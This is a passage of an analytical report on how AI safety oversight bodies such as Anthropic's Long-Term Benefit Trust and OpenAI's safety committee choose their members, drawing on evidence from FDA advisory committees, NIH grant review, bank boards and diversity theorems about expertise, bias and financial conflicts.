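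Appointing authorities also seem to like people whom another institution has already vetted. When Anthropic announced Richard Fontaine as a trustee, it noted that he had spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. The newest trustee, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology.

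The pool of candidates is small, so when one body gains a member, another often loses that person's expertise. Anthropic's trust lost its only alignment researcher when Christiano went into government. Since he joined OpenAI's board, his recusals have kept the US institute from using him for the work he knows best.

### Who does the choosing

The rules for appointing and removing members differ a great deal. In the table, a dash means that no public rule is known.

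| Body | Who chooses members | Term | Who can remove a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI Foundation board | – | OpenAI Foundation board |
| Committees and safety officers inside the companies | Management | Set by management | Management |
| Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust | Serving trustees, after consulting the company | One year | Serving trustees, by not renewing the term |
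| Anthropic board, majority of seats | The trust | – | The trust |
| Anthropic board, other seats | Stockholders, with the founders in control after the share offering | – | Stockholders |
| White House task force | The president | None | The president |
| US and UK testing institutes | Government departments, which hire the staff | Ordinary employment | The departments |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission, after an open call | Two years, renewable | European Commission |
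| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Three years | – |
| Bank of England rate committee, external members | Chancellor, after an open competition | Three years, at most two terms | The Bank's governing board, with the Chancellor's consent and on narrow grounds |

Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Since then the trustees have chosen their successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, compare this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* to the way a hospital's directors replace themselves. They say the trustees must seek and consider the views of the company's directors and chief executive on appointments. Trustees serve one-year terms so that they reassess one another often. This makes it easy to drop a trustee who does no work, but also one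 who annoys the others.

The trust's shift away from AI safety suggests that the trustees have not picked successors like themselves, as a group that chooses its own members might be expected to do. They may have wanted different skills, or the company may have steered them during the consultations. Outsiders cannot tell, partly because the trust agreement was still secret in October 2026. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points to a second unpublished document, a voting agreement that might oblige the trust to choose directors in certain ways. The same month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can block important company decisions. That would be a stronger power than the advance notice of certain decisions that Morley and colleagues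 describe.

Stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, if a large enough supermajority agrees. The required supermajority grows over time.

The trust chooses only some of Anthropic's directors. Before the company filed to go public, holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors elected Yasmin Razavi. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will take control of those three seats, with 50.1 percent of the vote. If the founders cannot agree, their votes will be divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders lose this power after 90 days with fewer than three of them in their company.

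A vacancy can change who controls a board. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May 2026, and loops reports that the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. His departure left the trust with three of the six remaining directors. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. The trust had gained its majority when Vas Narasimhan was appointed and lost it within months, without any change to the rules. A 2024 post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, had already asked whether the trust was filling its seats on schedule.

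The board sets up its own committees. Its safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both chosen by the trust, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominations and governance committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic can use an exemption because the trust controls the board. Amodei, a senior executive, will therefore have some say in who joins the board that supervises her, though the trust still makes its own choices.

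OpenAI has no comparable outside elector. The foundation's board chooses its own new directors, decides which of them sit on the safety committee, and appoints the company's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not pick Christiano, but they had some influence on the kind of seat he fills. The OpenAI Foundation links his appointment to commitments it made during their year-long reviews.

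Presidents and ministers can fill seats faster. Trump named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force in a single announcement and can replace them just as quickly. When one person chooses the members, it is clear who is responsible for the choice, but a member who owes that person both the seat and a government job has good reason not to disagree with them in public.

The Bank of England's search for an external member in 2024 shows how a minister can fill a seat through open competition. HM Treasury's *Candidate Brief* (2024) invited anyone to apply with a CV and a letter. Applicants had to show independence of thought and experience of using economic expertise at a very senior level, but did not need British nationality. Two Treasury officials and two former external members of Bank committees interviewed the shortlist. The Chancellor then appointed Alan Taylor, an economics professor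 at Columbia University. The new member could expect a parliamentary committee hearing before starting. Because the criteria favour eminent economists, open applications probably change the pool less than they seem to, but they let qualified strangers compete with the Chancellor's acquaintances.

The EU and UN panels also began with open calls. The UN's drew more than 2,600 candidates for 40 seats. The Secretary-General proposed a list, and the General Assembly approved it. The panel can have at most two members per country and two per employer, so no one government or company can fill it with its own people. The Secretary-General still had plenty of room to choose within those limits.

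### The legal duty to be "fairly balanced"

American law also regulates the mix of members that nomination produces. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to groups that advise the president or a federal agency and have at least one member from outside the federal government. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions the committee performs.

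Judges have struggled with this because the Act does not specify which points of view count. In 1983 a federal appeals court in Washington accepted that it could enforce the requirement, but it let stand a commission made up mostly of business executives, reasoning that the commission's task was to find savings in government. Six years later three judges of the same court considered a food safety committee that had no consumer advocates. The government won because one judge thought the committee was balanced and another thought courts could not decide the question, while the third thought it broke the law. In 2008 an appeals court in California went further and refused to review the balance of trade advisory committees at all, because it saw no usable standard.

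Courts have sometimes been stricter. In 2020 a judge in Washington ruled against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement, and ordered it to stop work until it complied with the law. The commission still issued its report that December, with a notice about the ruling attached. A plaintiff seems able to win only when a committee's members have almost no variety, and the ruling may come after the committee has done most of its work.

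The Act does not cover company boards or committees, or the Super Intelligence Force, whose members are all federal officials. If the government asked a panel of outside experts to advise on releases, the requirement would normally apply, and the courts would face the same difficulty. A panel could be balanced between industry and academia even if all its members had similar views of catastrophic risk.

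### Why people accept

Pay is probably a minor attraction for most candidates, but it determines who can afford to serve. The Bank of England offered its external members £163,700 a year in 2024 for about three days a week, enough for someone to give up most other work. Joining Anthropic's trust can be very costly for anyone who owns the company's shares, because investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 and even a small holding could be worth a lot of money.

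Secrecy may discourage people who expect to disagree from taking a seat. An outvoted member of the Bank's committee can point to a published dissent, but a member of OpenAI's safety committee who opposed a release and lost would share the blame if it went badly, and might not be free to explain. Secrecy may also attract candidates who want access without scrutiny, so the committee could end up with fewer cautious members.

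Hope of influence can instead lead people to accept a seat. Christiano argued in September that developers can do a lot to improve matters by themselves, for example by slowing development or sharing evidence about risk, though he thinks governments will also have to coordinate. A candidate who believes this has a strong reason to accept a seat at a company whose safeguards look inadequate. That fits the second invented example, in which worried people accept more often. But Christiano is one person, and nobody knows how many equally worried researchers OpenAI approached or how many said no.

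Accepting a seat can also hurt a member's reputation. After Christiano's appointment, Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies were hiring officials to influence regulation. Colleagues who distrust a company may think a respected critic on its board makes it look safer than it is. Few readers of a company's announcement will also see a disclaimer like Christiano's.

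### Why people leave

At least five trustees and two directors have left their seats at Anthropic since 2023. Jason Matheny, who led RAND, left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left for the US institute. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson finished their terms. Luke Muehlhauser left the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Kreps runs a software company, and loops presumes that he resigned over a conflict of interest.

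The most recent trustee to leave was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August 2026, about seven months after joining the trust (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Stubbs filled one of the two seats open in October, leaving the other vacant. Cuéllar's move shows that a company can remove an independent overseer by hiring that person, and other trustees may notice that such jobs exist. This is true even though Cuéllar may have been the best person for the executive job.

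No public account of these seven departures mentions a dispute over safety. Most seem to have happened because few people are qualified to oversee an AI company, and those who are tend to have other work that conflicts with the role or another institution that wants to recruit them. An undisclosed disagreement could have contributed to some departures, but the stated reasons are plausible and there is no evidence against them.

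Members may also resign in protest. In 2022 the outside ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted eight to four against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans for such drones anyway, and nine members resigned. The company paused the project as the resignations became public. The protest probably helped, but the nine could not repeat it or vote on Axon's next product.

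Employees who object have a harder choice because they risk their income. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. While it lasted, people who left over safety had a financial reason to keep quiet, so the public learned less from resignations than it should have.

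### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, and ended it nine days later. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to advise on hard questions about the company's AI. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the behavioural economist Alessandro Acquisti and the former diplomat William Burns. Two other members soon drew criticism: Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

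Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying it was not the right forum for him. On 1 April a group of Google employees published a petition to remove James, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants. More than 2,000 employees signed it. On 4 April Google cancelled the council, which had never met.

James's defenders said that a company with users of every political opinion should hear from conservatives too. The petitioners answered that AI systems can discriminate against the groups she had spoken against, and that by giving her a seat Google had approved those views. This argument about balance was hard to settle because Google had not explained what each seat was for, and a council that checks products for discrimination needs different people from one that advises on relations with governments.

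The episode also shows how closely the steps depend on one another. Google had chosen the members in private and they had accepted, but after the public announcement, people who had agreed to advise on AI also had to defend their colleagues. Google could have learned of the objections earlier by asking its employees or outside groups about the candidates. Publishing the names for comment before appointing anyone would have been uncomfortable, but less so than cancelling the council.

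### What open calls, outside nominators and fixed terms change

An open call mainly affects the pool and nomination. In the first invented example, equalizing nomination rates alone would raise the cautious share from 10 to 18 percent, and equalizing acceptance rates as well would raise it to 25 percent. But an open call also selects for people who are willing to put themselves forward. He, Kang and Lacetera (2021) found in experiments that women were less likely than men to opt into a competition, and that the gap shrank when people were entered by default and had to opt out. An appointing authority could reduce this effect by also writing to qualified people who have not applied.

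Outside nominators change which people an institution considers, and perhaps the range of views among them. The US Federal Reserve offers some evidence. The president nominates the governors on its rate-setting committee, while regional boards choose the presidents of the twelve regional banks, subject to the governors' approval. *Making Sense of Dissents* (Thornton and Wheelock, 2014) found that dissenting governors usually wanted lower rates, while dissenting regional presidents usually wanted higher ones. The regional presidents also have their own staff and local contacts, so the method of appointment cannot explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern suggests that a board with several appointing authorities will hear more disagreement. On an AI committee, a scientific academy or a group representing users could nominate one or two members, and the company could choose the rest.

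Fixed terms protect members while they serve, and staggered terms, which end in different years, slow a change of majority. Reuters reports that Anthropic plans three-year staggered terms for its directors once the founders lose their special vote. With seven directors in groups of two, two and three, and one group up for election each year, replacing a majority would take at least two elections. These protections work only if the appointing authority cannot dismiss members at will. Members of the US vaccine committee had overlapping four-year terms, but in June 2025 the health secretary removed all seventeen at once. Fixed terms also don't stop members from resigning, and they keep an ineffective member in place for longer.

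*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers many of these choices. It offers a set of options, not a single model, because the right design depends on the board's purpose. It treats how members join and leave as a decision to make when the board is set up. A company usually has to choose a new board's first members, but it can let the board or someone independent choose later ones, and it can limit the grounds for dismissal. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms, combines several of these features. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped select the other members, and the public can suggest candidates. Members serve three-year terms, and the trustees who oversee the board can remove them for breaking its code of conduct but not for how they decide a case. No AI company has published an equivalent protection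 for the members of its safety committee.

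## What mix of expertise helps a committee judge well

Expertise can help a committee in three fairly separate ways. People who know a field may read its evidence more accurately. A group drawn from several fields may think of more ways for a model or its safeguards to fail. Expertise may also give members the confidence and authority to tell staff that their case is inadequate. The same person may not provide all three. For example, a young virologist might see a flaw that everyone else has missed but hesitate to press the point, while a retired general might be willing to challenge staff but focus on the wrong question.

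### What one release decision requires

Suppose a company's staff report that a new model could help a novice with some steps in making a dangerous virus. They have trained the model to refuse such requests, added a second system that blocks suspicious conversations, and arranged to ban users who keep trying. The committee has to draw on several fields to judge whether these safeguards are adequate.

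| Field | What a member from it could judge |
|---|---|
| Laboratory biology | Which steps defeat novices today, and whether the model's help would get them through |
| Machine learning | Whether the tests brought out the model's full ability, and whether new tricks would get past the safeguards |
| Statistics | How low a failure rate the tests really establish |
| Security | Who would try, how persistently, and whether they could spread requests over many accounts |
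| Public health | How far an outbreak might spread before anyone contained it |

The statistician's contribution is easy to underrate. If testers make 300 attempts to get past the safeguards and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 percent, because at that rate 300 attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. At 1 percent, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

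Hardly anyone has worked in all five fields. A committee can consult outside experts to fill gaps in its knowledge, as OpenAI did when it surveyed 14 of them about its test on the evolution of viruses. But some members need to know enough to recognize when a confident answer is wrong. Expertise in these fields also doesn't settle how much remaining risk is acceptable.

### Reviewers who know the topic best

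The most careful measurement of how much close knowledge of a topic helps reviewers comes from medical research grants. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has committees of working scientists score applications, then funds them largely in order of score. A reviewer who works on the same topic as an applicant should be a better judge of the proposal, but may also want that topic to get the money. The economist Danielle Li separated these two effects in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). Most of the details below come from an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), and the published figures may differ somewhat.

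Li assembled 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Scientists cite good researchers more often, so close applicants might have been better. Each committee has standing members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. To separate closeness from quality, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of standing members.

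Li also needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. Applicants for these grants usually have nearly finished results when they apply, so they often publish the work even without the money. Li matched each application to papers the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, which is too soon for the grant to have paid for them. She then counted how often other scientists later cited those papers.

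In simplified form, her model of the funding decision is:

*chance of funding = α₀ + α₁Q + α₂R + α₃(R × Q)*

Q is the quality of the application, and R records whether a reviewer is close to the applicant. α₂ measures bias, the bonus that applicants close to a reviewer get whatever their quality. α₃ measures expertise, or how much more closely funding follows quality when the reviewer knows the topic.

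Li found both bias and expertise. Each additional close standing member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent. The NIH funded about a quarter of the applications, so the increase was less than one percentage point, but it helped an applicant as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. The link between quality and funding was also more than 50 percent stronger for applicants with at least one close standing member. If the committees had treated these applicants like everyone else, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2 to 3 percent. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives the fall as about 3 percent in the published version of Li's paper. Li concludes there that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

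This small net gain may be smaller than it looks, because citations record what other specialists value. If established scientists are cited merely for being established, some of what looks like good judgement will be bias. The result also depends on the size of the bias. In Li's model, a biased reviewer recommends a project when its expected quality is above *U* − *B*, where *U* is the committee's own threshold and *B* is the size of the bias. The committee should listen to the reviewer when *B* is small, but once *B* is large enough it does better to ignore the advice. For example, if an employee would recommend releasing a system whatever the tests showed, the recommendation gives the committee no information.

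The same bias towards approval would do more harm on an AI committee than on an NIH panel. An NIH panel that backs a weak project wastes one grant, on average $1.7 million, whereas wrongly approving an AI model could do far more damage than wrongly delaying one. Li's study still gives a good reason not to fill a committee with people who have no connection to the subject, because the committee would lose relevant knowledge. Barring members with financial conflicts can cause the same loss.

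### Financial experts on bank boards

Knowing a field well does not necessarily make someone cautious about it. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) studied the independent directors of US banks, who have no management job or similar tie to the bank. Banks with more financial experts among these directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 crisis, by both balance-sheet and market measures. They performed slightly better than other banks before the crisis and clearly worse during it. An earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), found that the damage during the crisis was greater at larger banks.

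Minton and colleagues think the results are consistent with expert directors supporting the extra risk. These directors may have understood the risk well. Shareholders keep the profits when a gamble succeeds, while creditors, deposit insurers and taxpayers bear part of the loss when it fails. A director who works for the shareholders and understands finance may therefore see advantages in a gamble that a less expert colleague would miss.

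But the banks may have chosen the directors to suit their plans. A bank that intends to buy complicated securities has a reason to recruit people who understand them, and it would probably have taken the risk anyway. Both explanations fit the correlation, and both could be partly true. There would be stronger evidence that expert directors increase risk-taking if it fell at banks that lost one for an unrelated reason, such as death or compulsory retirement.

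A study of 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany from 2004 to 2009 provides a partial check. In *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) found that banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. Members, many of them ordinary customers, own these banks, so pressure from outside shareholders is a less convincing explanation. Froneberg and colleagues suggest that entrepreneurs on the boards were overconfident. This is also a correlation, but finding it in two such different kinds of bank makes coincidence less likely.

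AI companies could have the same problem if directors who know the industry help them take larger risks more skilfully. Expertise can also make people more cautious, as it seems to have done with Paul Christiano, who wants OpenAI to stop improving its training algorithms for now. An appointing authority therefore needs to ask what candidates would use their expertise for and whose losses they would take into account.

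### Experts who join for one meeting

No committee of reasonable size can have a specialist in every topic that may come before it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles this by adding temporary voting members who know the product or disease under discussion. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that temporary members filled half of the voting places at 88 drug meetings.

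The study compared each group's majority vote with what the FDA did within the next year. The temporary members' majority matched the agency's action in 77 of the 88 meetings (87.5 percent), and the standing members' majority matched it in 71 (80.7 percent). Chance could easily explain this gap. The two majorities differed in only 18 meetings, and the agency's action matched the temporary members' majority in 12 of those. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

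Chaudhry and colleagues report one statistically significant difference. When most temporary members disagreed with the FDA's eventual action, they had favoured the product in 9 of 11 cases, compared with 10 of 17 for standing members. However, the study's footnotes add up to 9 of 17 for standing members, and so few cases are weak evidence of a pattern. On panels for stomach and bowel drugs, any difference went the other way. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, estimated that chairs and standing members had 1.5 times the odds of voting yes that other members had, but the difference was not significant.

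The temporary members may have contributed even though the votes were similar. Members vote after a joint discussion, so if a specialist persuaded everyone else, their votes would match. Agreeing with the FDA also doesn't prove that a member was right, especially since the agency picks the temporary members. To measure their contribution, researchers would need to know how each person leaned before the discussion.

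Inviting a virologist to one meeting looks like an easy way for an AI company to fill a gap in its committee's expertise, and the drug panels provide no good evidence that doing so biases the decision. The danger is that if management does the inviting, it could pick a different specialist for each model, with a fair idea of what each would say.

### Who objects, and who gets a hearing

Votes on FDA medical device panels give some idea of which members are willing to oppose approval. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, analysed 49 meetings, 43 of which ended with a majority for approval. Three-quarters of the voters were physicians. The rest were biostatisticians and other experts, including engineers, epidemiologists and bioethicists.

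After adjustment for other factors, the odds of voting against approval were about 2.4 times as high for this mixed group as for physicians. Each additional meeting a member had attended was associated with about 10 percent higher odds of a no vote. Whether a member was temporary made no significant difference.

But the engineers, epidemiologists and other experts in that group spoke about 210 fewer words than physicians, in meetings where the average member spoke about 1,250. Biostatisticians spoke about 370 more words than physicians. So the members most likely to vote no were among the quietest, and their colleagues may have learned of some doubts only from the vote. A chair could reduce this problem by asking every member for their main concern before general discussion starts.

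The study doesn't show whether the objectors were right or why experienced members objected more. They may have learned what companies tend to leave out, or the FDA may have kept inviting sceptics back. If they learned it on the job, Anthropic's trust loses this kind of experience through its rapid turnover, however distinguished the replacements are.

Criticism may influence committee members more than praise does. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored research proposals, saw other people's scores and could then change their own. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. How close the other evaluators' fields were to their own made no measurable difference. One doubtful member from an unfamiliar discipline might therefore sway a committee by raising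 the doubt before the decision, and presumably could do so even if the doubt were mistaken.

### The theorem that diversity beats ability

People from different fields may also be useful because they get stuck in different places. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that seems to prove something much stronger, that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals. It concerns a finite set of possible solutions to a problem, one of which is the best. A "problem solver" is a rule that takes any solution as its starting point and returns either the same one or another. The theorem needs these assumptions:

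- All solvers rank the solutions in the same way, and no two solutions tie.
- A solver never makes a solution worse, and using the same solver twice running achieves nothing extra.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- From every solution except the best, at least one solver can find an improvement.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.
- Members of a group take turns, each starting from the latest result, until nobody can improve it.
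- There is an unlimited supply of copies of each solver.

Under these assumptions, with probability one, there are numbers *N*₁ and *N* such that a random group of *N*₁ solvers outperforms the best *N*₁ solvers from a random pool of *N*.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand:

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 returns | Solver 2 returns | Solver 3 returns |
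|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Averaged over the four starting points, solver 1 scores 0.75 and the others about 0.69 each. Ten copies of solver 1 still score 0.75, because they all get stuck at b. Solvers 2 and 3 together score 0.81, although each is worse than solver 1 alone. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d and score 1. The theorem extends this idea to larger groups. A large enough random group almost certainly contains every type of solver, so it never gets stuck. The top performers from a much larger random pool are all copies of the single best solver.

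In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that Hong and Page's theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. They already guarantee that everyone together will succeed, that the best solver alone will sometimes fail, and that copies of that solver are no help. The theorem also relies on having many copies of each solver, which an employer choosing among applicants does not have. With six types of solver, it might compare fifty drawn at random with the best fifty out of 10,000 drawn from the same six, and those best fifty would almost certainly all be copies of one solver. Thompson also found that the theorem was false as published, because Hong and Page had left out a condition about ties.

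Hong and Page also supported their claim with a computer simulation, in which ten random solvers beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced the result, but groups she chose for maximum diversity did worse than the typical random group. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness.

Defenders have answered some of Thompson's criticisms. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) report that Page showed how to get around the problem with ties, and that Kuehn argued that Thompson's other points do little harm to the way political theorists use the result. They add that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones, contrary to Thompson's claim. Nine random solvers beat the nine best in 97.6 percent of their own 1,000 simulation runs, though by only about 2 percent on average.

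Grim and colleagues also found a more serious limit. In the original simulation, the values of neighbouring solutions are unrelated, so a solver that does best on one problem has no advantage on the next, and the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. When the researchers changed the problems so that skill carried over, groups of experts usually beat the more diverse groups. Romaniega drops the clones, adopts what he considers more realistic assumptions, and proves a reverse theorem in which ability beats diversity. These versions seem closer to the work of a release committee, since a virologist's skill carries over from one model's biology tests to the next.

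The theorem also doesn't apply to a simple vote for or against release. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) shows that the theorem's assumptions cannot all hold with only two options. Some solver must be able to move from the worse option to the better one, but that solver would always find the right answer alone, which the assumptions rule out. The theorem fits better at an earlier stage, when a body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group proposes improvements to safeguards and members can build on one another's ideas.

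Diversity helps a committee when its members make different mistakes and can recognise a better answer once somebody offers it. If five reviewers each have a 40 percent chance of noticing a particular flaw, but all look for the same things and so notice or miss it together, they will miss it 60 percent of the time. If their chances are independent, all five will miss it only about 8 percent of the time. But variety does not make up for a lack of competence, since five independent reviewers who each have a 10 percent chance of noticing the flaw would all miss it 59 percent of the time.

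Recognising the better answer may be the harder condition to meet. In Hong and Page's model, every solver sees at once that d is better than c. On a real committee, a biologist may point out a dangerous gap in the safeguards, but the machine learning researchers may be unable to tell whether it is serious. Members therefore need some knowledge of one another's fields and enough time to explain their reasoning.

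### Seats for lay members and affected groups

Some drug panels have both a patient representative and a consumer representative. At the 34 meetings on stomach and bowel drugs, Khan and colleagues counted 476 votes, including 27 by patient representatives and 28 by consumer representatives. Together they cast fewer than two votes per meeting, which will seldom change the outcome. The case for these seats therefore depends mostly on what the representatives add to the discussion, which vote counts cannot measure.

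AIDS research provides a well-known example of lay people contributing useful knowledge. In the late 1980s, activists, many of whom had HIV, told scientists that patients would drop out of drug trials or secretly take other medicines if the rules were too strict. Many scientists came to agree, and activists gained seats on committees that planned federal trials, as the sociologist Steven Epstein has described in detail. The activists knew how patients behaved, which the scientists needed to understand and had partly missed. But the activists had also taught themselves a lot of the science, so they were not typical lay members.

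Letting affected people speak seems to achieve less than giving them a seat. The device panels studied by Maisel-Campbell and colleagues held open public hearings, but voting members spoke in the question sessions at only 10 of the 49 meetings and questioned patients at only two. A representative with a seat can at least keep asking questions during the deliberations, where members do most of their talking.

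How much a lay member would add to an AI committee depends on the decision. If the committee is judging how a chatbot affects people in distress, users and their families may know of failures the staff have never seen. Biological misuse threatens nearly everyone, and no group of users has special experience of it. A lay member judging that risk could still press the company to say plainly what it is accepting on other people's behalf, but would have to rely on colleagues to interpret the tests. A hospital doctor or public health official would probably contribute more.

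Some patient representatives have industry ties, so a company should check their independence as carefully as it checks a scientist's. It should probably also appoint more than one representative and pay for them to get technical help, since a single lay member among specialists could easily end up speaking as little as the engineers on the device panels.

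## What financial ties do to votes on drug committees

Checking committee members for ties to industry is useful only if those ties affect their judgement. Drug advisory committees are the best place to find out, because both the ties and the votes are on record. Members tell the FDA about their financial interests before each meeting, an official reads out the relevant ones at the start, and the transcript usually shows how each person voted. Researchers can therefore compare the votes of members who heard the same evidence at the same meeting but had different interests.

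A conflict of interest is a tie, usually financial, that gives a member a personal stake in the decision. On a drug committee, the tie may be to the company seeking approval, called the sponsor, or to one of its competitors. The FDA can exclude a conflicted member or grant a waiver that lets them take part because the committee needs their expertise. People with the largest stakes rarely vote, so the voting records mostly cover moderate ties.

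### The largest study of members' votes

The most informative study is Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014). It covers 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It compares members who had no ties with members who had ties only to the sponsor and with members who had ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

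| Member's tie | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest in the sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Financial interests in the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the tie made no difference. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the first and last results but could easily explain the middle one.

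An odds ratio of 4.97 does not mean that these members were five times as likely to vote yes. Odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. If half of the members without ties vote yes, their odds are 0.5/0.5 = 1. Multiplying by 4.97 gives odds of 4.97, and 4.97/(1 + 4.97) is about 83 percent. In general, if *p* is the share of untied members who vote yes and *r* is the odds ratio, the share among tied members is:

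*rp / (1 − p + rp)*

The effect in percentage points depends on how popular the drug already is:

| Yes votes among members without ties | With odds ratio 1.16 | With odds ratio 1.49 | With odds ratio 4.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 27% | 55% |
| 50% | 54% | 60% | 83% |
| 80% | 82% | 86% | 95% |

Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, has given similar figures in public. AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* reports her estimate that a tie to the sponsor may raise a member's chance of voting in the sponsor's favor by about 10 percentage points overall. She said the chance rose from 50 to 85 percent for members who advised the sponsor or owned a stake in it.

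These estimates are less precise than they look. Calculating back from the p-values gives a plausible range of about 1.6 to 15 for the true odds ratio for advisory board members, so we can be fairly confident of the direction of the effect but not its size. For members with ties to both sides, the range is roughly 0.8 to 1.75. That range includes 1.49, the estimate for ties to the sponsor alone, so the study does not prove that ties to both sides matter less, let alone that they are harmless.

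The detailed results do support the idea that exclusive ties are worse. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, The Milbank Quarterly's press release for the study, lists three exclusive ties that went with more votes for the sponsor: owning part of the company, sitting on its advisory board or steering committee, and giving paid talks for it. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to favour the sponsor than members with no ties. Consulting, the most common tie at 34 percent of reported conflicts, is not listed among the ties that went with either more or less support for the sponsor.

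It is not clear whether joining an advisory board changes anyone's mind. An adviser may become loyal to the company or want to keep the work, but the company may also have recruited people who already believed in its drug. Comparing the same member's votes before and after the company hired them would help separate these explanations. The distinction matters less to someone choosing a committee, because if the tie predicts the vote, the company starts with an advantage either way. However, excluding the adviser might also exclude a well-founded opinion.

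### Why other studies find less

An earlier study by Peter Lurie of Public Citizen, a consumer group, and several colleagues had produced a puzzling result. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006) covered meetings from 2001 to 2004 and compared members within each meeting, so that a strong drug that nearly everyone supported would not distort the results. Members with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely as untied members to vote for the drug. Members with ties to the sponsor were 0.74 times as likely, but that figure came from only 11 meetings, and its margin of error ran from 0.39 to 1.39.

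The FDA objected that a yes vote hurts competitors, so members with ties to competitors had voted against their financial interests. Lurie and colleagues suggested that any industry tie might reflect a generally favourable attitude to industry. The FDA also assumed that competitors always lose from an approval, but a company with a similar drug in development may welcome a lenient decision that it can cite later.

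The agency then paid a consulting firm, Eastern Research Group, to repeat the analysis with more data. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) covered 172 meetings on drugs, medical devices and biological products such as vaccines. Members with sponsor ties were 15% less likely to vote yes and members with competitor ties were 13% more likely, but neither difference was statistically significant.

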